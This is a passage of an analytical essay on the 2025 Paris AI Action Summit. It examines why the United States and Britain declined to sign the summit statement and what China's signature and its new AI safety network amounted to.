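DGA Group concluded from Vance's early departure that "any collaboration would be on American terms". Chavez thought Washington had more to lose than that implies. He urged it to offer other countries joint investment and technology transfers, and warned that "America First" could otherwise become "America Alone". If America needs partners, Europe has some bargaining power, though perhaps not enough to change a summit text.

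Chavez described Macron's "third way" as a third pole of AI power, meant to compete with the United States and China and counterbalance them. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Anne Bouverot used the same phrase at a hearing on 5 February, when she told deputies that France wanted to favour smaller, open-source models. At the same hearing Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, hoped that France could break deadlocks and propose a model of governance, as it had for the oceans and the internet. France could try both to compete and to mediate, but Washington and Beijing have less reason to trust a mediator that says it is their competitor.

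Other sceptics put more of the blame on Washington. Worldcrunch wrote that the problem "isn't the language — it's the worldview", and noted that Trump had already pulled the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The article also describes the rivalry with China as "polluting" international negotiations. But if Washington was turning against multilateral texts in general, it would probably have refused to sign wherever the summit took place, and we could learn little about Europe from the refusal.

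Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, thought the failure went wider than France. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, they welcomed the move away from existential threats, as Kurbalija did, but concluded that the summit had exposed "the absence of a unified democratic consensus on AI regulation". Scholars had long predicted that American regulation would drift towards the EU's, but they thought a "Trump factor" was now nudging the EU towards the American approach. Their example was the EU's decision to abandon a planned law on liability for harm done by AI.

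In *The Paris Summit*, written for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio and Francesco Tasin (2025) agree with the sceptics that "Trumpian politics" was breaking up international alignment on AI. They also join the critics of the statement, complaining that it contained no substantial commitments on safety. They still wanted Europe to stay in the summits and work there with "like-minded partners". Such work could be useful, but it would not bring Washington and Beijing together.

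### Paris did not test the question

Safety advocates objected to the statement whoever signed it. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, went as far as urging governments not to sign, according to CSIS. The critics' case has these premises:

1. A common frame on AI risk would set out which dangers governments should address together, and how.
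2. The Paris statement did neither.
3. A government could therefore sign without accepting anything new about AI risk, or refuse for reasons unconnected with it.
4. China's signature and America's refusal thus do not show whether the two could agree on AI risk, and two more signatures would have changed little.

Many people have argued for the second premise. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had left discussion of risk "not so much deprioritised as excised". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused Macron of turning a safety summit into "a showcase for France's tech industry". Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that when so many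 countries draft a text together they often settle on the smallest common denominator, and that here the signatories "just committed to talking more" about rights. If she is right, the broad coalition that optimists admire was one reason the text required so little.

French officials denied that they had dropped safety. Chappaz told the deputies that the summit had put safety at the centre of the discussion even though the word was no longer in its title. She pointed to a French institute for evaluating AI systems that the government had set up just before the summit. The institute is evidence of French policy on safety, but it does not show that the United States and China discussed safety in Paris.

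The critics did not all want the same thing from a stronger summit. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next summit to deal with both the risks of AI and the need for "democracies to keep the lead". The second aim would be hard to write into a text for Beijing to sign.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, went further, telling Davies that the statement's "weakness led countries not to sign", which implies that a tougher text would have won more support. This fits part of Britain's explanation, that the text avoided harder questions about national security. Campos and Touzet similarly thought the British refusal could be read as a defence of what Bletchley had begun. But Tegmark's claim fits the United States badly. Torchio and Tasin report that the American delegation objected to any mention of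 existential risk, as well as to references to the environment and a role for the UN.

The third premise can also be challenged, on the grounds that a government unwilling to sign such an undemanding text would be unlikely to sign a demanding one, so the American refusal was informative after all. Ó hÉigeartaigh's answer is that safety and security need separate talks, limited to the most advanced models. He thought Washington would accept these more easily because they would not involve regulating AI broadly across society. If so, the Paris statement was too weak to be a common frame and also too broad to attract the Americans.

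### The questions that divide them

Much depends on whether the United States would have signed a statement with different wording. The Americans reportedly objected to three subjects, existential risk, the environment and the UN. The statement does not mention existential risk, but it kept the other two. When a deputy asked about the word "inclusive" in the title of one of the summit's round tables, Bouverot answered that the organisers had chosen the titles well before the previous fortnight, and so not for political reasons. France had evidently not chosen its words to provoke Trump. Tasioulas and colleagues found some common ground between Vance and the signatories, since both spoke of curbing the power of dominant companies and making AI good for workers.

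If records showed that the Americans had offered modest changes, that would favour the optimists, because a more flexible host could then have succeeded. The sceptics' case would be stronger if Washington had rejected any shared text or demanded that France give up its main aims. The United States and China both endorsed a later summit text, the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with 84 other countries, which looks like good evidence that wording matters. In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, however, Nawar argues that Washington turned down the Paris statement because it "opened the door to supranational constraints". On his account, the Americans objected to the kind of governance the text might lead to, and different wording would not have changed that.

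They also disagree about how much China's signature mattered. The optimists would have a stronger case if China had accepted language it used to resist, or had changed a policy afterwards. If the statement only repeated what China was already saying about the UN and developing countries, China conceded nothing by signing, as the critics of the text would expect.

CSIS found a lively discussion of loss of control at the side events but very little in the official texts. Evidence that American and Chinese officials had negotiated over severe risks in the formal sessions would count heavily against the critics, even though the statement included no result from such talks. Without that evidence, the side events show only that researchers and campaigners were still interested in the risks.

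The host's effect is harder to establish. India co-chaired the summit, so even China's signature was not purely a European achievement, and the American administration was new. The most useful comparison would be with a summit that had a different host but the same governments in Washington and Beijing. If both signed a similar text there, that would suggest that France's choices or Europe's position had been an obstacle. If both signed only a narrower text, the content probably mattered more than the host. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested Singapore as a possible bridge because it had worked between Western and Eastern powers on cybersecurity.

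The United States and China may not have needed a host, since their Geneva talks in May 2024 took place outside the summit series. If they agreed on particular dangers without European help, that would strengthen the sceptics' case. It would also support the critics of the text, because it would show that the two could agree on risk once they discussed it. Optimists would need to show that the negotiators had relied on something from the summits, such as shared wording or the International AI Safety Report. Chappaz, who became France's digital ambassador in December 2025, still saw a role for her country. She says in Fondation France-Asie's *Reflections on the New Delhi AI Impact Summit* that governing AI requires "all major powers to be at the table", and that France is building "a third path" with its partners in the face of the "Sino-American technological duopoly".

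## Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. According to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, it did not immediately explain its decision. The best evidence of its motives is Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the leaders on 11 February, together with press reports of American objections, most of which rely on unnamed sources. Britain gave reasons, which ministers repeated for five months without saying which sentences they had wanted to change.

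### Vance's speech

Just before Vance spoke, Narendra Modi appealed for global governance and standards that would "address risks and build trust", Hallam reports. Vance took the opposite line from the start of his speech, which lasted about 15 minutes. He told the leaders that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of the first summit in the series, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

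He then made four points:

1. American AI would remain "the gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and for businesses.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration would follow a "pro-worker growth path", in which AI created jobs and made people more productive without replacing them.

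None of these is an argument against a particular sentence in the Paris statement. Vance dismissed safety concerns, saying that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing" about them. He added that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The French government's own AI commission had raised much the same suspicion in 2024. CSIS observed that the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's decision to emphasize opportunity and investment over rights and risks. The statement's paragraph on safety had only three sentences, so it is an unlikely reason for the American refusal.

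Vance complained that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He also said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, burdened small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users. heise's *AI summit in Paris* reports that he criticised the EU's AI Act too, but in this part of his speech he named only the two older laws. He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, saying America "cannot and will not accept" it.

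The Paris signatories had not endorsed any of these laws, but their statement did conflict with Vance's speech on one subject. They promised to keep addressing the risks that AI poses to "information integrity", and Vance saw government action against misinformation as a threat to free speech. The phrase is not among the reported American objections, but an administration with his views would have had trouble signing a statement that included it.

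Vance also spoke at length about China, without naming it. He said hostile adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threatened everyone. He told the other leaders that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" and "never pays off in the long-term", and gave the examples of cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

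After that warning, signing alongside China would have been awkward for Vance. But rivalry with China alone does not explain the refusal, because the Biden administration had restricted chip exports to China for a year before both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Vance offered everyone else a partnership. He said that America did not want or need to "go it alone" and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He invited other governments to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". But the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, so other countries could buy and use the technology with little say in how it developed. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that Vance's message to Europeans was "you're actually not the ones who are making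 the calls here". The article is online as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.

Vance left right after his speech and missed von der Leyen's and Macron's addresses, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), a summary of Reuters' reporting. CSIS notes that von der Leyen also chose to focus on action and optimism, and that she described AI leadership as still "up for grabs".

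Accounts conflict about Vance's other exit, from Macron's dinner the night before. The Times, in an article reposted by Storyfa as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reported that he walked out "in protest at comments by China". Worldcrunch reported that he left just before China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was due to speak. In his speech, Vance thanked Macron for a lovely dinner and joked that he had come for the "free wine". He also held private talks with Macron and von der Leyen, so leaving the hall early did not mean that he was refusing to deal with Europeans.

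### The reported American objections

No American official objected to the text on the record. The best-placed source, an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks, told the Financial Times that the statement's language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The newspaper pointed to one of the six priorities, "reinforcing international co-operation to promote co-ordination in international governance". However, the official's government may have wanted the blame to fall on Washington.

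The Times reported, without giving a source, that the Trump administration opposed the talk of "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal. According to heise, Politico also identified the wording on sustainability and inclusion as the obstacle. In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites another Times report, from the summit's first day, according to which the Americans had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio and Tasin list the same three subjects, so they may have relied on the same report.

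Many other outlets mentioned American concerns, but they mostly repeated what others had published. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* says the United States "reportedly raised concerns about the wording". CSIS similarly writes that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the references to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Most of the coverage may therefore be based on reporting by three newsrooms.

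The objection to inclusion and diversity has better support, because it matches what the administration was doing and saying in public. In his speech, Vance attacked "ahistorical social agendas" in AI and recalled an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the refusal was unsurprising because the administration "blacklists these terms". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri also expected it, and told Coffey that the vocabulary of "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not among Washington's priorities. These are outsiders' judgements, however, and journalists could have guessed the same motive without inside knowledge.

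The objections differ in how much France would have had to give up to satisfy them:

| Reported objection | Source | Place in the statement | What France would have had to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism | Official of a signatory country, in Unique Tokens | One of the six priorities, and the paragraph on governance | Much of the text's purpose |
| Inclusion and diversity | None named, in Storyfa and CSIS | The title and several priorities | The title and some adjectives |
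| The environment | None named, in RUSI and CSIS | The title, one priority and the work on energy | A main theme of the summit |
| The United Nations | None named, in RUSI | The commitment to two new UN bodies | The clearest plan for future governance |
| Existential risk | None named, in RUSI | Absent | Nothing |

The Americans may have demanded that the declaration leave out existential risk. It did not mention the subject, and neither did the draft of 30 January. But France had little interest in including it anyway, so the omission is poor evidence that the hosts were making concessions to Washington.

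### Would different wording have been enough?

There are two main explanations for the American refusal. One is that the new administration objected to wording that the negotiators could have changed. The other is that it would have refused any text of this kind.

If the wording was the obstacle, we would expect the Americans to have asked for changes, and to sign a later text without the phrases they objected to. If they opposed any such text, we would expect them not to have bargained seriously, and to have been withdrawing from other international commitments at the same time.

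The first explanation has some support. The Times reported that the Americans pushed for deletions. If they had already decided not to sign, their only reason to do this would have been to weaken the text for others. Vance said he wanted the right kind of international regimes. Most importantly, the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so it did not oppose every AI summit text, although it may have been unwilling to sign any in February 2025.

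The Trump administration was abandoning international commitments. Less than a month after Trump's inauguration, Worldcrunch noted that, besides leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, he had sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, boycotted the UN Human Rights Council and dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

The administration also had no finished AI policy. Vance told the leaders that it was still developing an action plan. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from holding back private companies. Because the administration had not yet settled its own approach, it had good reason to avoid a shared statement on global governance, whatever its wording.

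The organisers do not seem to have thought that redrafting would help. According to PYMNTS, a source close to them told Reuters that they had expected the refusal because of American resistance to stringent regulation. The statement contained no stringent regulation, so if the source was right about the motive, France could not have met the objection by deleting anything.

Russell Wald of Stanford University told Reuters that the US administration had come to believe that "safety equals regulation, regulation equals losing that opportunity". Someone who believes this could object even to a text as mild as the summit declaration, because its vague promise of cooperation might lead to rules. Nawar's argument about "supranational constraints" is similar.

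The text did contain some protection against such constraints. In the first paragraph of the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories accept that "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies". eTrade for all points out that diplomats would normally have written "should" instead of "must". An administration worried about its sovereignty could have cited that sentence if it had wanted to sign.

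The new administration had only 15 days between Trump's inauguration and the Commission's "final version" of 4 February to read the text, take a position and get changes made.

The text had not moved steadily towards the American position before then, either. In the drafts that Hersey compared, the language on the environment became weaker, which would have suited Washington, but the UN's role grew, which would not have. The drafters were more likely responding to several governments at once than trying to please the Americans.

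After the EU's vote closed on 6 February, any substantial change would have required consulting 27 governments again. That was inconvenient but possible, since the first vote had taken little more than two days and the leaders were not due to meet for another five days. France could probably have organised a second vote if it had had a compromise to offer.

Finding a compromise was harder. France could have offered a neutral title and fewer references to inclusion in return for an American signature. This would have addressed the objection to the vocabulary but not the one to multilateralism, which is the best-documented objection. To address that as well, France would have had to remove most of the governance paragraph, including the commitment to the two new UN bodies. It might then have lost support among developing countries, an important part of its coalition.

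The wording was probably a real obstacle, but small edits would not have removed it in February 2025. Washington might have signed a much narrower text about innovation and jobs, but France would have had to give up much of what it wanted from the summit. Records of American drafting proposals could still overturn this judgement by showing that the Americans asked only for a new title and a few deletions, in which case France missed an opportunity.

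### Britain's stated reasons

Britain seemed much more likely to sign. In January, a minister had written to the House of Lords that the country was "set to play a key role" in Paris, according to UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance*. Prime Minister Keir Starmer sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in his place. eTrade for all called Starmer's absence a clear signal of British unease with the direction of the summits, though he may have had other reasons for not attending.

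On the first day of the summit, Kyle told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations" and was engaging fully with the French, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. On the second day, Downing Street at first would not comment on "live" discussions. Once the refusal was public, it said the summit statement did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it", according to the Press Association's report in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Downing Street also said it agreed with much of the text.

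Ministers kept to this wording when asked for more detail. On 26 February, Patrick Vallance, the science minister, repeated both reasons in a written answer to a question about whether Britain would suggest amendments (*Artificial Intelligence*, Vallance, 2025). In the Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government would have needed to remove. Vallance said that he was happy to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

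Another peer, Lord Effingham, raised the refusal in July. Twycross (2025), the Minister for Gambling and Heritage, replied in a letter dated 24 July. She repeated the Downing Street statement almost word for word and, like her colleagues, did not identify any passage in the declaration. She added that Britain still planned to legislate on AI, and that its law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

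Feryal Clark, a technology minister, gave the most informative official explanation. She told Parliament on 7 March that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but had not reached agreement on all parts of it (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). A British government source similarly told Reuters that the country had been unable to amend specific language. *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reports that on the evening of the refusal, the minister responsible for AI also spoke of "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with".

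Britain negotiated over the wording but failed to get the changes it wanted. France's refusal to change the text enough for a neighbour that accepted most of it suggests that it was unlikely to make the much larger changes Washington reportedly wanted. But France may have held back because it thought Britain would follow the Americans whatever France offered.

Both British complaints about the text are fair. The Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The Paris signatories named neither as a risk, and on global governance they promised little more than reflection and dialogue. Britain also seems to have been shifting its focus towards security before it refused to sign. CSIS notes that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute only days after the summit.

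Vagueness is a strange reason for Britain to reject a text that is not legally binding, since vague language usually makes signing easier. Britain had accepted general language at Bletchley. It could have signed in Paris and published its reservations, as Italy did during the EU's vote.

A person close to the British government gave the Financial Times almost the opposite reason, calling the wording "too restrictive". A text can be too vague about security and too restrictive about something else, such as growth or energy use. But Britain had already signed a treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, so it had little reason to fear the Paris statement. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* shows, however, that peers were still asking in June 2026 when Britain would ratify the treaty.

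Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the UK government disagreed with.

Clark told Parliament that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and the impact of AI on the workforce. Sustainability was therefore not why Britain refused to sign the main statement, although the Americans reportedly wanted that theme removed. The cybersecurity agreement also gave Britain some of the security content that it found missing from the main statement.

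### Whether Britain followed Washington

A Downing Street spokesman denied that Britain had followed the American lead, saying "This isn't about the US" and describing the decision as a matter of national interest. The next morning Alex Norris, a minister, also denied that Britain was simply copying Washington. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025) quotes him as saying that the government decides according to "what's best for the British people".

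City AM reports that the prime minister's spokesperson said on 11 February that Britain was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This part of the denial is hard to believe, because American objections were public by 10 February, when Kyle talked to Politico about the negotiations and called the United States an "unignorable force". Officials working on the same text would at least have seen the press reports.

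Britain had good reasons to stay close to Washington. Trump had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, and the BBC understood that the British government would not retaliate immediately. Labour also wanted American investment in AI. Refusing to sign was an easy way to show goodwill, because the statement committed its signatories to so little. Heise cites reports that the British government thought a joint declaration was worthwhile only if the leading AI nation supported it, and that it did not want to oppose the Americans.

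Some British companies welcomed the decision for this reason. Tim Flagg, the chief executive of UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, told the BBC that it kept open opportunities "to work closely with our US partners". His colleague Matt Warman, a former digital minister, told The Times that Britain was right to try to attract American investment, but he thought the failure to agree on wording was probably a sign of more disagreements to come.

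Yet Britain was not doing everything Washington wanted. During the summit, Kyle promised that the government would not soften its online safety rules to appease the Americans. He also said it would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies, according to the Times article on Storyfa. These policies would have affected American businesses far more than the Paris statement, so if Britain was trying to please Washington by not signing, it was making a relatively small concession.

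Experts disagree about how much each motive mattered. CSIS says the two countries refused for "very different reasons", which largely accepts the British account. Tasioulas and colleagues think Britain refused both because of its strategic alignment with the United States and because it already preferred less precautionary regulation than the EU's. Tennison thought it unclear whether the government objected to any part of the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump".

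Britain's stated reasons were probably sincere, but they do not seem strong enough to have stopped it from signing if the United States had signed. The text would have been just as vague about governance and security, but refusing would have separated Britain from both its closest ally and its European neighbours. Britain founded the summits, and it seems very unlikely that it would have done that over a lack of "practical clarity".

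### What Britain's absence meant for a European host

The EU's vote had given France 27 signatures in advance, but Britain had left the EU and could decide for itself. Its refusal showed that a European host could not count on all the other large European countries. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that Britain was undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

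When Britain refused to sign, France lost a partner that could have helped it get the United States and China to agree on severe risks. Britain had hosted the only summit in the series whose declaration both countries signed, and its AI safety institute had signed an agreement with the American one in April 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Britain and the United States had the strongest technical expertise on the main security challenges of AI.

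France did reasonably well at getting Britain to take part, but badly at brokering an agreement on the statement. Kyle came to Paris, Britain signed three of the smaller agreements, and Clark promised that it would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits. Although the British said that they had worked closely with the French team throughout and agreed with much of the statement, the two governments could not settle the rest. The gap between Washington and Beijing was much wider than the one between Britain and France.

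The lesson for a future European host depends on why Britain refused. If Britain really wanted more on national security, a host could persuade it to sign by treating AI risk more seriously. Such a text might also appeal more to Washington, since Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the Americans would accept narrow talks on security more easily than broad ones on society. But if Britain was mainly avoiding a disagreement with Trump, better drafting would not have helped, because Britain would have signed only if the United States did.

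Campos and Touzet, writing for RUSI, still saw promise in cooperation between Britain and the EU "grounded in scientific risk assessment", though they thought neither could solve AI governance alone. Such work would not require both to sign the same summit statement. Macron said countries could still sign in the hours after the summit. Britain did not, and its ministers were still explaining why in July.

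## What China's signature committed it to

China sent a far more senior official to Paris than to Bletchley Park. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, led the delegation as President Xi Jinping's special representative. The vice-minister who went to Bletchley did not have the title of special representative, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

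Zhang's rank suggests that Beijing took the summit seriously, but not that it came to discuss the dangers of AI. He was responsible for industry, information technology and workplace safety. On tours of Chinese factories and laboratories in 2023 and 2024, he mostly talked about using AI to modernise manufacturing, which fitted well with the summit's focus on investment and innovation.

The invitation went back to Xi's state visit to France in May 2024, when the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI. China said in the declaration that it was willing to attend the French summit and help prepare it, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). China in turn invited France to the governance meeting at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. When the Chinese foreign ministry announced Zhang's trip on 7 February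 2025, it described the visit as carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. China had offered to come while Joe Biden was still president, so it was not simply taking advantage of Donald Trump's dislike of such meetings.

Zhang spoke on 10 February. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi had put forward in October 2023. He called on other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate more on innovation, share the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. He spoke of safeguarding security, but Xinhua's summary mentions no particular danger.

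Zhang met Emmanuel Macron the same day. Macron thanked Xi for sending Zhang and reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", its wish to act independently of other powers.

China's foreign ministry gave its official view of the signature in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025). Guo said that signing "shows our positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI", and that the summit had "mentioned the 2025 World AI Conference" and spoken highly of China's work on a UN resolution about helping countries build AI capacity. The Paris statement mentions the conference but contains no praise for the resolution. The signatories only acknowledge "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions", without naming one or crediting any country. Guo may have meant remarks made at the summit, but his answer gave the impression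 that the statement was more favourable to China than it was.

A reporter then asked about JD Vance's attack on authoritarian regimes and the American refusal to sign. Without mentioning the United States, Guo said China opposed ideological dividing lines and "overstretching the concept of national security", a common Chinese complaint about American chip controls.

### The Paris text and Chinese policy

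Most of what China endorsed in Paris was already its policy:

| In the Paris statement | Chinese position |
|---|---|
| Two new UN bodies on AI, as promised in the Global Digital Compact | Had agreed with France in May 2024 that AI governance should rely on work at the UN |
| Help for developing countries in building AI capacity | Had led a UN resolution on this, adopted in July 2024 |
| Open AI models, "in compliance with countries frameworks" | Promotes open-source AI, subject to Chinese law |
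| Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | Treats national sovereignty over AI as a basic principle |
| Continued work on "information integrity" | Already controls what AI systems may produce |
| The 2025 World AI Conference, as a place to follow up | Hosts the conference |

When China's foreign ministry announced Zhang's visit, it said it hoped the summit would advance the Global Digital Compact and that other countries would attend the Shanghai conference. The leaked draft of 30 January, a week earlier, already included both points, so China probably did not need much persuading to sign.

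The drafts do not show who proposed mentioning the Shanghai conference in the statement. If China did, France made a small concession for a valuable signature. The other signatories endorsed a Chinese event as a place "to follow up on our commitments", and that endorsement was probably the only new thing China gained from the statement.

The wording on open models was loose enough that China did not have to change its laws. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to run safety checks, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content. A Chinese company can therefore release a model openly and still have to censor it.

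The promise on "information integrity", which was so awkward for Vance, was just as easy for Beijing to accept, because China could count its existing controls as fulfilling it. The signatories also promised to continue work on transparency, and China had rules on that too. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found strong overlap on the need to tell users more about AI systems.

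The call for "multistakeholder" cooperation, in which companies and campaigners take part alongside governments, looks like more of a concession. The United States promoted this approach for governing the internet, while China has long wanted states to be in charge. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for Carnegie, Basu (2026) writes that Beijing has been wary of the American model since the 1990s. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese documents on AI also favour involving a wide range of groups. Beijing can do this by including universities and companies that the state supervises.

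### Human rights

The language on human rights is the hardest to reconcile with Chinese policy. The statement's signatories describe an approach that will make AI "human rights based" and call for a global reflection that includes respect for human rights law. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberties. If he is right, China endorsed a principle it does not follow at home.

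China had accepted language on human rights before, though, both at Bletchley and in the American-led UN resolution on AI that it co-sponsored in 2024. Its declaration with France that May also included respect for "sovereignty and fundamental rights", as China Daily reported. Putting sovereignty first allows a government to argue that each state decides how to protect rights on its own territory. The Paris statement does not pair the two, so its wording is slightly less comfortable for Beijing.

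Even so, neither passage requires a government to do anything. One describes the summit's approach and the other proposes a discussion. The statement does not define a rights-based system, require reporting or provide for outside review. China does not seem to have been embarrassed by the phrase "human rights-based", which Xinhua's English-language report *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) included in its account of what the signatories had agreed.

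The phrase put a small but real burden on Beijing by giving critics something to quote back at it. The drafters had dropped the monitoring of earlier promises. That monitoring would probably have been a greater burden on China, since it would have involved some checking.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

China's best-known speaker at the side events was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She appeared with Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, at a forum run by the Tony Blair Institute. Two accounts of her remarks on the report give very different impressions.

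Fu Ying, who leads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), said that the report had received much attention in China (*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, Tsinghua CISS, 2025). She found one passage especially thought-provoking, in which the report says that the decisions of societies and governments will determine how the uncertainty about AI turns out.

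Hersey reported for MLex that she told Bengio the report was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 pages of a 400-page Chinese translation. He took this as disparagement.

She could easily have said both. Her own centre had good reason to leave an awkward joke out of its record, while the joke supported Hersey's argument that the summit had sidelined safety. She had read 100 pages of the report within two weeks of its release, which does not suggest contempt, and she complained about its length, not its findings. Chinese scientists had also contributed to the report. According to Singer and colleagues, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert advisory panel.

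Fu and Bengio disagreed more seriously about open models. She argued that openness helps people find and fix safety flaws, and that the secrecy of some large companies was more worrying. Bengio replied that criminals and other bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness makes problems easier to spot. Fu's view matches China's commercial interests, because many leading open models are Chinese, but it is also common among researchers elsewhere.

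She was gloomy about working with the United States and blamed American efforts to hold back Chinese technology. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in 2019 that humanity could keep AI under control if the two countries cooperated. If they used advanced AI against each other, she had said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

Fu no longer held government office, and her remarks did not commit China to anything.

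### The Chinese AI safety network

At the forum, someone asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute. She answered that it now had an equivalent, set up with government support. This was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event in Paris on 11 February, the day of the leaders' session. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the event, said the association would represent China in talks with safety institutes around the world, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

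*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists eight member institutions of the association. They include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two bodies linked to the industry ministry. The association seems to have been meant mainly for foreigners, since its website was only in English.

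The British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff when it was set up, and it tests advanced models itself. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, the Chinese association, and no sign that it would test models. Some of its members run tests, for example to see whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but they were already doing so before they joined. In *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a Geopolitechs writer who attended the summit called the association a loose network with no secretariat and doubted that it would achieve much without authority and resources.

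Fu said China had chosen a network so that everyone could take part. Singer and colleagues suggest a more political reason, that a network spared the government from choosing among several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become China's official institute. The network's name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

China had a practical reason to create such a body before Paris. The international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, not including China, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or China had been slow to set up an institute. Once CnAISDA existed, the lack of a Chinese counterpart was no longer a reason to exclude China.

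CnAISDA went further on severe risks in Paris than the governments did. In a document it shared at the launch event, reproduced by Singer and colleagues, it proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, and called for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. It also proposed that the UN be the central place for negotiations, with safety institutes working alongside it to discuss common risks and share good practice.

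This is evidence that influential Chinese experts were willing to discuss a common framing of AI risk. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese government, because its relationship with the association was unclear. Singer and colleagues think some of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mostly because it wanted a part in international discussions.

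### Cooperation or a cheap gain

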